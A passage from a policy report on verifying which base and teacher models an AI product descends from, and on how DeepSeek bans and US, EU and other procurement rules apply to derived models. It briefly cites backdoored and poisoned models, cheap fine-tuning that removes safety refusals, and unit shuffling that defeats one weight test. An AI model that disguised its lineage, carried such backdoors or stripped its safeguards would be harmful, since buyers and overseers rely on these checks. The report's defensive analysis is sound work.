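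The base model's licence may also require disclosure. Kimi K2.5's licence, as quoted by a user in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor might not have met this requirement at first. The clause doesn't help customers of smaller products, and it depends on Moonshot to enforce it.

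For models on Hugging Face, a buyer can look at the parent tag that Lambert and Brand used to count derivatives. The uploader fills in the tag, and nobody has to check it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a study that found more than 60% of models on the site had no documented parent. A tag is a useful lead, but a missing one doesn't show that the developer trained the model from scratch.

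The supplier's nationality is a poor guide too. The Indian company Sarvam, which won backing to build a sovereign Indian model, now resells DeepSeek.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a fingerprint that identifies one exact file, so it can reveal a swapped download. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The chance that two different files produce the same 64 characters by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so false matches are not a practical concern.

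If a vendor downloads Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, and changes one of them, the new hash will look nothing like the old one, although the model is practically the same. Adding a word to the description at the start of the file also changes the hash completely. A different hash therefore shows only that the files differ in some way.

A digital signature shows who approved a file. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if the file has changed since it was signed. It doesn't detect a misleading label, because a vendor can rename Kimi and sign it with its own key, and that signature will be valid. An attacker who steals a key can also produce valid signatures.

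Neither method is much use to customers of a hosted service, because they never receive the weights. The vendor could publish the hash of one file and run another.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software in a product. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the House committees recommended one. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Both were first made to list ordinary software, but their current versions can also describe AI models and datasets.

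A supplier can use either format to record a model's name, version, licence and hash, and to link it to the models it was derived from. If every supplier did this, a government could search thousands of products for Kimi K2.5 in minutes.

A file can be valid even if its entries are false or the supplier has left out a model's ancestors. A program that fills in the list from Hugging Face tags will find no parent for most models. A signature shows only who issued the list and that nobody has changed it since. The list also goes out of date as soon as the vendor swaps a model.

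### Comparing weights

A statistical test can recognise a model after changes that would defeat a hash. One common measure treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers, u and v, and calculates their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The similarity is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If fine-tuning changes the weights by 5% of their overall size, in a direction unrelated to the original, the similarity is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or 0.999. If the change were as large as the original weights, the similarity would still be 0.71.

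Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA, a tool that uses this measure and three others. It reads samples from the same positions in each model, so it needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte model. They compared the original Mistral-7B with a heavily compressed copy, whose hash would not have matched any file Mistral had published. The similarity was 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

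Unlike a hash, a similarity test can miss small changes to a model. Tanveer's backdoor in Phi-2, for example, altered so few weights that it would barely affect the similarity score. A buyer therefore needs the hash to confirm that a model is an untouched copy, and the similarity test to find out where an altered model came from.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose result has a more exact meaning. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, which perform small parts of its calculation. Their order is arbitrary, because shuffling them together with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Fine-tuning doesn't change this order. If thousands of units in one model each most resemble the unit in the same position in another, the two models almost certainly started from the same weights.

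The test gives a p-value, the probability that two models with independent starting points would agree at least this closely. An auditor who treats any p-value below 0.001 as a match will wrongly report a match for one in every thousand unrelated pairs.

| Test | Related models found | False alarms | What defeats or limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact test | 69 of 69 pairs | Set by the auditor's threshold | Shuffled hidden units, different architectures |
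| Zhu and colleagues, second test | All related pairs tested | About as many as expected on 141 unrelated pairs | The p-values are only approximate |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 comparisons | Deliberate disguise, a parent missing from the database |
| Thakur and Khoury, public Llama 2 models | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7 | Needs models with compatible designs |

A vendor could try to hide a base model by shuffling its hidden units after fine-tuning, which takes little effort and defeats the exact test. Zhu and colleagues' second test matches up the corresponding units before comparing the models, so shuffling doesn't defeat it, and it still detected the relationship after they retrained entire layers from scratch. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) also disguised models without changing their behaviour, and their own score stayed the same. But their main experiments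 used GPT-2 and other small networks, which are far simpler than Kimi.

These scores are very good, but the samples are small. By the 3/n rule, no false alarms in 107 comparisons is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.8%, and the comparisons weren't independent because they involved only 15 models. A low false-alarm rate matters because an auditor has to compare each product with many possible parents. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, if an auditor compared an original model with all 37 bases in modelDNA's database and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be about 31%.

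A model's origin is harder to detect after heavy further training. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two weight-based scores fell clearly on some extensively fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, while the score from a method based on the models' internal computations stayed close to 1. Zhu and colleagues' exact test still identified a model that had received 750 billion further tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. Anysphere used about three times as much computing on Composer 2 as had gone into its base model. Computing is only a rough guide to how much the weights changed, because Anysphere also used it to generate attempts at coding tasks, but the published accuracy may not hold for Composer 2.

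For a merge, an auditor can estimate how much each parent contributed. If y is the merged model's weights and x₀ and x₁ are its parents', then

y − x₀ ≈ β(x₁ − x₀)

and β is the second parent's share. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the shares in one merge to within 0.011 of the published recipe. The auditor has to have the right parents to compare it with.

A match between two models doesn't show which was derived from the other. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated pairs usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web. The score is suspicious, but to settle the dispute an independent auditor would need both sets of weights, more than one kind of test and dated training records.

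### Comparing answers

Anysphere doesn't publish Composer's weights, so customers can't run any of these tests on it, but they can compare its answers with those of possible base models.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that sends the same prompts to the product, the suspected parent and several unrelated models. It tests whether the product agrees with the suspected parent more often than with the closest unrelated model. This comparison is needed because all good models agree on some answers, so a raw match rate means little. Suppose the suspected parent is Kimi, and the product matches it on 140 of 400 prompts and the closest unrelated model on 100. If the two counts were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests.

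The product's hidden instructions, filters and tools can change its answers and weaken the match with its underlying model. Distillation can cause a match between models that share no weights, so the test may wrongly identify a teacher model as the base model. The test is best used to decide which vendors to question further.

A developer can also plant a mark in its own model, such as a secret prompt that produces a particular reply. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), these marks survived compression, and most survived further training on two public datasets. But to check a product for Kimi this way, a buyer would need Moonshot to have planted a mark and to share the secret.

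### Why a teacher is harder to establish

Weight tests can't detect a teacher model that supplied only training text. Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent of its teacher, and Thakur and Khoury's test separates distilled models from true descendants. If someone trained Llama on R1's answers, as in case E, a weight test would correctly identify Llama but not detect R1.

The remaining evidence is the student's writing. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify teachers from their students' summaries and answers. Shared phrases alone were unreliable, but patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech worked better because students tended to pick up their teachers' preferred patterns.

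*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) starts with a fixed list of possible teachers, as most such studies do. It scores each candidate and picks the one with the highest score. If the real teacher isn't on the list, a method like this will pick the wrong model. A high success rate in an experiment with four candidates, where guessing would be right a quarter of the time, can't be assumed to hold for a product that might have learned from any of hundreds of models.

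*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the student with its own base model, which helps to separate what the teacher added from what was already there. An auditor therefore has to identify the base model before looking for the teacher. The auditor also rarely knows which prompts the developer used. When the researchers tested DeepSeek's distilled models, they had to use public prompts instead.

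Most leading models may already have been distilled from one another. If Kimi was trained on Claude's outputs and a third model was trained on Kimi's, the third model may write like Claude even if its developer never used Claude. A model that identifies itself as DeepSeek may likewise have learned the name from AI-generated text on the web.

The best evidence of which teacher models a developer used is in its own records: the training files, the programs that generated them and the bills for using other companies' models. A government that can't obtain those records should treat the result of an output test only as grounds for suspicion.

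### Products that use several models

Many products use more than one model. A DoorDash founder wrote that the company passed lower-level AI work to Kimi K2.6, and its research lab was also using Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Tolomia. A coding agent could send difficult bugs to an American model and simple edits to a cheap Chinese one, then change the rule the next day because a price had fallen.

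A declaration signed on the day of purchase can't cover a product that switches between models. Even without such switching, a product's model can soon change, as when Anysphere replaced Composer 2 with Composer 2.5 after two months. Outside tests can miss a model that a product seldom uses. If 5% of requests go to an undisclosed model at random, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 test prompts will reach it. A miss is more likely if the product uses that model only for a task the tester didn't try.

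The vendor needs to keep a log of the time of every request, the exact model version used and the company that ran the model. The log can leave out the prompts, so it needn't create another store of private data. The identifier Fynn found seems to contain a date and a version number, which suggests that Cursor's software already distinguished between versions when it sent a request. Keeping such a log should take little extra work for a vendor whose software does this.

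### A minimum lineage record

The example below is for an imaginary coding agent built on Kimi K2.5.

| Entry | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Product version | Version 3.2, with the hash of every weights file | Recalculate the hashes on the machine that serves customers |
| Base model | Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI, with the hash of the original download | Compare the hash with Moonshot's, then run a weight test between base and product |
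| Later changes, in order | Full fine-tuning on repaired programs, then compression to 8 bits | Examine the training records and the files saved after each step |
| Teachers | DeepSeek-R1, for answers to maths problems | Examine the training data and the bills or logs from generating it |
| Other models it can use | Qwen, for summarising long files | Compare the request log with the hosts' bills |

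The vendor should write "unknown" where it doesn't know something. It can say which teacher models it used, but it probably can't say which ones Moonshot used for Kimi, and answering "none" would be a guess.

A buyer who receives the weights can do most of the technical checks itself. For a hosted product, the vendor can keep the weights on its servers and let an independent auditor run the checks there. The auditor has to take the samples directly, because a vendor could otherwise supply samples from a different model. The auditor can then confirm that customers get the inspected model by sending the same prompts to the inspected files and to the live service, with random sampling turned off. Small differences in hardware may change an occasional word, but most answers should match.

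The vendor should update the record before each new version goes live, and the auditor can return unannounced to check a few dates in the log. If the vendor won't give anyone access to the weights, the buyer can still compare answers, but should mark the base model as declared rather than verified.

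## What existing bans and procurement rules cover

A government could learn from a lineage record that its coding agent runs on Kimi K2.5, but most of the bans below would not apply, because they name only DeepSeek, and often only its app. One American order is much broader and covers DeepSeek's weights even on a machine with no network connection.

To apply the rules to the five cases, we assume that the model in A, B and C is DeepSeek's, that the American vendor in D started from Kimi, and that in E a company unconnected with DeepSeek trained Llama on R1's answers.

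### Bans on devices and networks

Virginia's governor signed Executive Order 46 on 11 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. It forbids any "employee or contract employee of any agency" to download or use DeepSeek's AI application on government devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Texas and New York already had bans, and New York's covers the application on state-managed devices and networks.

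Virginia's order clearly covers case A. On its most natural reading, it leaves out case B, because an official who uses R1 through an American cloud provider is not using DeepSeek's application. Neither is a colleague who runs the downloaded weights on a state laptop. Leaving out these uses is roughly right if the concern is the risk to data. But New York's governor also gave censorship as a reason for a ban, and R1 still refuses some political requests when it runs without DeepSeek's filters.

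South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 because of its data collection and the risk of leaks (The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). Ministries did this mainly by blocking the service, but a block does not affect weights downloaded from Hugging Face.

Australia's ban is worded more broadly. A direction issued on 4 February 2025 by the head of its home affairs department requires government bodies to remove "DeepSeek products, applications and web services" and to prevent their use. R1's weights could well count as a DeepSeek product, since DeepSeek made them and released them under its own name, so a department with R1 on an isolated server would have to ask whether the direction applies.

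Taiwan's digital ministry restricted DeepSeek in public agencies and critical infrastructure at the end of January 2025. It placed DeepSeek in an existing category, products that endanger national cyber security, citing cross-border data transmission and the risk of leaks. Kimi's app could fall into the same category without a new ban. It is less clear whether the category covers weights on an isolated machine, since they transmit nothing.

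The Czech warning described earlier is more precise than any of these, because NÚKIB exempted open models that run locally and can't reach the company's servers.

### From an application to a model

The US Senate bill S. 765, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, follows the pattern of the state bans. Its sponsors introduced it in February 2025, and it has not become law. It would require the White House budget office to write standards for removing DeepSeek's application from federal technology. The bill would also cover any successor application or service from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or a company High-Flyer owns.

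A file of weights is neither an application nor a service, so the bill would probably miss cases B and C. An agency's lawyers might argue that any program running a DeepSeek model is a "DeepSeek application", but that is a strained reading. "Successor" would cover DeepSeek's next app but not an app from Moonshot.

Congress used broader language in the defence authorisation act of December 2025. One provision applies to artificial intelligence developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, so it covers A, B and C regardless of who runs the model. The Defense Department must remove such AI from its systems, and contractors may not use it to perform defence contracts, with exceptions for purposes such as research. The provision also allows for excluding AI from other companies tied to China. That might cover case D, depending on whether an American agent built on Kimi counts as Moonshot's AI or the vendor's.

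A separate part of the same law covers the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Neither part covers the civilian departments, which include the agencies that handle taxes, pensions and veterans' medical records.

### Order 2026-01

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) closed that gap with Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. The order has a release date of 24 July 2026, but DHS did not publish it in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, until 20 October. The fullest account of its contents is Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

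DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a council of federal officials examine a supplier and lets it recommend excluding that supplier. The secretary of defence, the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence can then each issue an order for their own part of the government. Order 2026-01 therefore leaves out national security systems and systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence.

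The Act is not limited to Chinese suppliers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described it as the broadest way to bar a product from federal contracts when discussing the defence secretary's public statements about Anthropic, an American company. The first order under the Act concerned Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm, and bound only the intelligence agencies and their contractors. According to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), it covered all products and services of Acronis and its affiliates. The DeepSeek order also covers products made by other companies.

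Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and take them off lists of approved products. They must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

Bot Mutiny's summary mentions third-party products only in the removal command, but EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) applies the purchasing ban to them too. The difference hardly matters in practice, because an agency that bought such a product would have to remove it at once.

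The order does not bind private companies in their own business, but it can affect their federal work. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that a standard contract clause prohibits contractors from providing or using excluded products while performing a contract. A consultancy that used R1 to write a report for the Department of Agriculture could therefore breach its contract, even if nobody at the department used R1.

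### The risks DHS gave as reasons

Most of the risks DHS listed come from DeepSeek's own service. DHS wrote that DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where government agencies have extensive powers over private companies' infrastructure. It warned that DeepSeek collects personal information when users open an account and may track them. Prompts from officials could give China useful intelligence about Americans or government programmes. DHS also cited NowSecure's research on the iPhone app.

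All of this applies to case A. It applies to case B only if the cloud provider secretly forwards prompts to DeepSeek, and it does not apply to case C.

DHS gave one reason that does concern the weights: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." Old pickle files and custom loading code can carry malware, but a safetensors file can't run any. "Vulnerabilities" might mean a hidden trigger, insecure code or weak resistance to hijacking. CAISI had measured R1-0528's weakness to hijacking on downloaded weights, and those results would have supported DHS's point much better than a study of an iPhone app.

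The interim measures are also best suited to detecting the app. Until agencies have removed everything, DHS encourages them to monitor incoming and outgoing traffic, log activity and flag anything unusual. Those logs would show an official's phone contacting DeepSeek. An isolated server running R1 sends no outside traffic, so the agency would have to search its machines for the model files.

### Exceptions and a confusing deadline

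An agency can ask in writing to keep a product, but it has to give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical part of its work, and describe any other way of reducing the risk. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, decides whether to grant the request.

The agency with an isolated server could make a good case, since it could show that DeepSeek receives nothing. But it has only 60 days from the order's "issuance" to apply. If issuance means 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order. If it means the publication date, the deadline is 19 December. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the notice that settles which date applies.

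Agencies may have received the order privately in July, which would make the early deadline less unfair to them. But a software vendor might not have learned of the order until October, after its customer's deadline for requesting an exception.

### What "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could mean

To a programmer, an implementation is usually working code that carries out a method. DHS probably meant something looser, such as any installed or hosted DeepSeek model. The wording determines how far the order extends along a chain of derivative models.

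| Product | Does the order cover it? |
|---|---|
| American app that sends prompts to DeepSeek's API | Yes |
| R1 on an American company's cloud | Yes |
| DeepSeek's own distilled Llama and Qwen models | Yes, as DeepSeek products |
| R1 1776 or MAI-DS-R1, which American companies fine-tuned from R1 | Very probably |
| Llama that another company trained on R1's answers | Unclear |
| Kimi K2, which uses a design close to DeepSeek-V3's | Probably not |
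| American model on a server program that includes DeepSeek's open-source code | Probably not, though the words could reach it |
| Payroll software whose programmers used DeepSeek as an assistant | Probably not, though the words could reach it |

Fine-tuned models are the easier group. Perplexity and Microsoft started from R1's weights, and most of the knowledge in their models came from DeepSeek's training. It would be odd if an agency had to delete R1 but could keep a copy that Microsoft had trained a little further. Heavy further training doesn't obviously change this, because the vendor still used DeepSeek's weights to develop the product.

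Case E is harder. Someone had to run R1 to get the answers, so the Llama model was literally developed using a DeepSeek model, and a cautious vendor would assume that the order applies. But the finished model contains no DeepSeek weights and sends no data to DeepSeek. Of the risks DHS listed, only the vague one about vulnerabilities could still apply, for example if Llama had learned insecure coding patterns from R1's code.

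An order that covers case E would also have no obvious limit, because it might then cover a model trained on case E's answers. Many developers train on web pages, some of which now contain text that DeepSeek's models wrote. An order that covered all of these developers' models would exclude much of the American industry as well.

The order's purpose suggests that case E is not covered, although the literal wording favours covering it. Purpose is the better guide here because a literal reading would also cover the payroll software. But a vendor can't safely rely on the narrower reading until DHS confirms it, so the table below marks the case as unclear.

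Kimi K2 is another difficult case for the programmer's reading. Moonshot trained K2's weights itself but used an architecture much like the one DeepSeek had published for V3. If borrowing a published design counted, the order would cover many models from many companies and countries. None of DHS's reasons applies to a design, which describes how to arrange the calculations.

Even with a clear definition, agencies would have a practical problem. Third-party uses of DeepSeek are hard to track, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. An agency can search for the app by name, but to find a renamed descendant of R1, it needs a truthful vendor or access to the weights. Tests of the weights don't detect whether a model was trained on another model's outputs.

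### The federal contract clause on AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts used across the US government, has tried to write a general rule for foreign AI. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* quotes the draft's ban on "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities" and warns that the ban extended to foreign open-source components.

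That draft would have settled case D, since Kimi is plainly a foreign component. It would also have excluded the models of Mistral, a French company. Read literally, it might have excluded Google's Gemini, because Google DeepMind does much of its work through a British company.

GSA replaced the ban in June with a set of tests, which Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe. Contractors would have to "maximize" their use of systems that pass all of them:

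- An entity incorporated in the United States and subject to US law develops, manages and operates the model.
- No foreign government can compel disclosure of government data or of details that would endanger the system.
- No entity under an adversary government's direction, influence or control develops or operates the core model, the data storage or the part that generates answers.

The June proposal still allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source code and published research, if they created no security risk or foreign control. Because it used the word "maximize", a system that failed a test would also not necessarily have been excluded.

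These tests separate who runs a model from who made it. If an American cloud company serves R1, the operator is American, which reduces the risk of a foreign demand for data, but the core model was still developed by a Chinese company. To fail R1 because of its developer, GSA would have to treat DeepSeek as subject to the Chinese government's influence, which is easy to argue given China's intelligence law.

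Industry objected to the limits on open models. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported complaints from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. BSA, a software trade group, asked GSA to drop the foreign-origin limits on open-source components. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) quoted Nvidia's Bruce Andrews as writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That principle works well for privacy, since DeepSeek can't leak data it never receives, but badly for slanted answers or a hidden trigger, which depend on who trained the model.

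GSA issued the final clause in the autumn, effective 19 October. It is a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from the normal purchasing regulations before it finishes a formal rule. The clause covers government purchases of chatbots, agents and similar products that process government data. It normally excludes tools that contractors use only internally. The consultancy that wrote a report with R1 might therefore comply with GSA's clause and still break the one that enforces order 2026-01.

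GSA kept requirements on origin and foreign control in its AI contract clause but added an exception for some open models. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, the clause makes the usual distinction between fully open models, which come with their training data and code, and open-weight models, which don't. The main contractor must pass the foreign-control requirements on to suppliers of open-weight models, but not to suppliers of fully open models or open-source components.

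DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model under these definitions, and so are the Kimi and Qwen models that American companies have built on. The distinction has some logic, because an outsider with the training data and code could look for poisoned documents or even repeat the training. But finding 250 bad documents among billions would be difficult, and few buyers could afford to retrain a large model.

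The final definition of a subcontractor includes only firms that handle government data. When an American vendor runs Kimi, Moonshot never sees the customer's prompts, so it isn't a subcontractor, and the vendor has nobody in Beijing to pass the requirements to. If a hosting company runs Kimi for the vendor, it does handle the data, so the requirements would bind it even though it had no part in training the model. The vendor itself remains responsible to the government.

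Some of the clause applies regardless of a model's country of origin, and would work as well against a badly fine-tuned Llama as against Kimi. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes a model's answers significantly more biased or less truthful, or weakens its safeguards. The government can run its own automated tests and suspend a model at any time.

The June proposal also protected contractors from having to hand over model weights. If the final clause does the same, the government can't demand a copy to compare with Kimi's. It could still ask the vendor to let an auditor run the comparison on the vendor's own servers.

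### Two rules that name no company

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk data transfers, in force since April 2025, restricts deals that would give China or a company based there access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. The rule applies to health records when they cover more than 10,000 people in a year.

A private hospital that paid for DeepSeek's API and sent it 12,000 patients' referral letters would be making a restricted deal. The hospital could go ahead only with security measures that keep the Chinese company from reading identifiable data, but a hosted model has to process the text of a letter to summarise it. The rule would still apply if the hospital only removed the patients' names.

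The result would be the same if the hospital had chosen Moonshot's API, because the rule depends on who can get the data. The rule has large gaps for other purposes. A secret draft contract may contain none of the sensitive personal data the rule lists, and official federal government business is exempt. The rule also would not cover a hospital that ran any of these models on its own isolated server, however the model behaved.

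The EU's AI Act places duties on a model's "provider" rather than banning models by country of origin. The provider is usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market. A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model may also count as a provider.

The European Commission's guidelines from 2025 use computing as a rough test. The modifier becomes a provider if

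computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used for the original model

Anysphere's further training for Composer 2 used about three times as much computing as training the base model, or about nine times the threshold. If it sold Composer 2 in Europe, Anysphere would have to document its changes and summarise the data it used. Moonshot's responsibility for Kimi would not cover that work.

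Case E would normally fall far short. Suppose the maker fine-tunes a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 100,000 of R1's answers, each 5,000 tokens long. That is 500 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. For a model of a given size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the modification takes about 1/30,000 of the compute used to train the original.

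The amount of computing used to modify a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to leak passwords with as few as 750 poisoned examples. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed nearly all of that model's refusals for under $200. Neither change would come near the one-third threshold. The guidelines let the Commission consider how much a model has changed, so the threshold need not decide every case.

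The Act applies a stricter test to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring. A company that puts its own name on such a system takes on the provider's duties even if it has changed nothing. Under the DeepSeek bans, by contrast, a renamed product can go unnoticed if its parent model is unknown.

### The rules applied to the five cases

The table uses the most natural reading of each rule and considers only the buyers that rule applies to. For the EU, "covered" means that whoever modified the model becomes a provider. The GSA row uses the June tests and assumes that the official in case A got the app, and the buyer in case C got the weights, for free and without a contract.

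| Rule | A. DeepSeek app | B. DeepSeek weights, US cloud | C. DeepSeek weights, isolated server | D. US agent built on Kimi | E. Llama trained on R1 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia order 46 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| South Korean restrictions | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Australian direction | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered |
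| Taiwanese restriction | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered |
| S. 765 (not law) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| US defence law, December 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| DHS order 2026-01 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| GSA contract clause | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Unclear |
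| US bulk data rule | Covered above the thresholds, with exemptions | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, modifier as provider | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered after heavy training | Not covered |

The GSA row looks strange because the clause regulates purchases. It doesn't cover an official who installs a free app, which is the most exposed case, so agencies need a separate device ban for it. The clause would also cover case C if a contractor sold the agency a server with R1 already installed.

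If the vendor in case D had started from R1 instead, order 2026-01 would very probably apply, although the customer might see the same brand, American servers and price either way.

### Banning uses without the stated risk

A veterans' hospital that runs R1 on an isolated server to summarise letters would have to remove the model or get an exception under order 2026-01, because it belongs to a civilian department. None of the reasons DHS gave about servers, accounts and prompts would apply to it. If the hospital instead sent the letters to a badly secured American service, its patients could have less privacy.

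DHS could defend the broad rule on practical grounds. Checking that every installation is isolated takes skilled staff, and an isolated server can become connected when somebody adds a tool. An order to remove everything is simpler to follow. Tests also can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor, so a government might reasonably refuse to rely on a developer that Chinese law can compel to help China's intelligence agencies.

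That second argument could justify covering case C, but DHS barely mentions it in the risks it has published. An agency that thinks the risk is an app leaking data may also choose the wrong precautions, such as blocking DeepSeek's servers when the real concern is code that R1 writes.

MAI-DS-R1 raises the same problem. It is a version of R1 that Microsoft retrained to answer questions R1 had refused, and an agency can run it on American servers. The order very probably bars it anyway. The order does not cover GLM-5.3, which has weak safeguards against hacking, because a different Chinese company made it.

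### Missing the same risk under another brand

Suppose an official at the veterans' hospital opens the Kimi app and pastes in a letter. The text goes to Moonshot, a company in Beijing that is subject to the same intelligence law as DeepSeek. Order 2026-01 does not apply, nor would S. 765 if Congress passed it. The bulk data rule probably wouldn't apply either, because it exempts official federal business and one letter is far below the threshold.

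A ban on DeepSeek would not cover existing products built on other Chinese models, such as Anysphere's Composer 2, which is built on Kimi, and Airbnb's assistant, which runs on Qwen. DeepSeek was the obvious target in early 2025, when its app had just reached the top of the App Store, but Alibaba's Qwen models now have far more downloads and derivatives.

The government lags behind new models partly because of the 2018 Act, which DHS used to exclude a named supplier after a review. DHS issued the DeepSeek order eighteen months after R1 came out. In that time, DeepSeek's competitors released several generations of models, and a developer can release a new one in weeks. Naming suppliers one at a time will keep the government behind, although it does force officials to produce evidence about each company.

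A product that no ban mentions may still be blocked, because many agencies let staff install only approved software. The approval process may reject Kimi's app for the same reasons as DeepSeek's, though it is hard to know from outside how often that happens. But an approver who checks only for DeepSeek's name would let Kimi's app through, and would have no reason to ask an American vendor which weights its model is built on.

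## How to write rules by hosting, access and lineage

A rule could cover both the Kimi app and the Kimi-based coding agent if it were based on how each product works instead of whose name is on it. Approvers would have to establish who runs the model and under which country's law, what data goes in, which tools and networks the model can reach, which models it descends from, and how serious an error would be.

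Lawmakers have tended to start with famous brands when writing rules. The law firm McCarter & English (2024) complained that the US government's ban on ByteDance's apps, including TikTok, reflected popular culture more than an informed view of cyber threats.

The procedure and contract clauses below are illustrations written for this report. No government has adopted them, and a buyer's lawyers would need to adapt them to local law.

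### What to establish

| Fact | How to check it | What to assume if nobody can say |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and governing law | Hosting contract and list of subcontractors | Any government could obtain the prompts |
| Data going in | A sample of real prompts, and every file an agent may open | The most sensitive data on any connected system |
| Tools and network access | Firewall settings and account permissions on the live machine | Everything the account is able to do |
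| Base models and teachers | The supplier's lineage record, with a test of the weights | A base model from the developer the buyer trusts least |
| Cost of an error | Interviews with the staff who do the job now | High |

Without the last column, a supplier that didn't disclose its base model would face fewer questions than one that admitted using Kimi. The people who do the work should judge how serious an error would be, since this isn't a technical question. For example, a payroll clerk is more likely than a security engineer to know how long it takes to reverse a wrong payment.

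### A decision procedure

1. Describe one use, such as "summarise referral letters", rather than a product. If the office also wants the model to send emails, that is a second use and needs its own decision.
2. List every company that will receive the prompts and every government that can make those companies hand them over. If the buyer would not show the data to one of those governments, it should find another host or refuse the use.
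3. Grade the model's access. Access is "contained" if the model only writes text for a person to read, or if its tools reach nothing but copies, with no working passwords and no unlisted outgoing connections. All other access is "live".
4. Grade the consequences. They are "high" if an error could injure someone, expose secrets or stop an essential service before staff could put it right, and "ordinary" if not.
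5. Use the lineage to choose tests. Any weakness that testers have found in a base model or teacher goes on the list, and stays there until the finished product passes the same test.
6. Find the result in the table.

| | Ordinary consequences | High consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Contained access | Test the traits that matter for the task | Run the same tests, and have a person check each result against its source |
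| Live access | Also test for hijacking and insecure code, and remove any permission the task doesn't need | Exclude the model if a company under a hostile government's law trained its weights. Otherwise test it and restrict it |

The developer's country decides the outcome only in the one cell where a failure could do great damage before anyone stopped it. The buyer's government has to specify which countries count as hostile. It should apply the exclusion to the base model's developer and to every company that later changed the weights, because any of them could have added a backdoor.

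A teacher model affects which tests the buyer runs but does not normally rule out the student. If the teacher started from the same weights as the student, the buyer should treat it as a second base model, because hidden traits pass much more easily between related models.

Buyers can often move a use from live to contained access. The hospital's scheduling agent has live access when it works in the real appointment system, but its access is contained if it works on the copy described earlier and staff review its changes before applying them. Reviewers could still miss a flaw in its code, so the hospital should test for insecure code either way.

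### The five cases under the procedure

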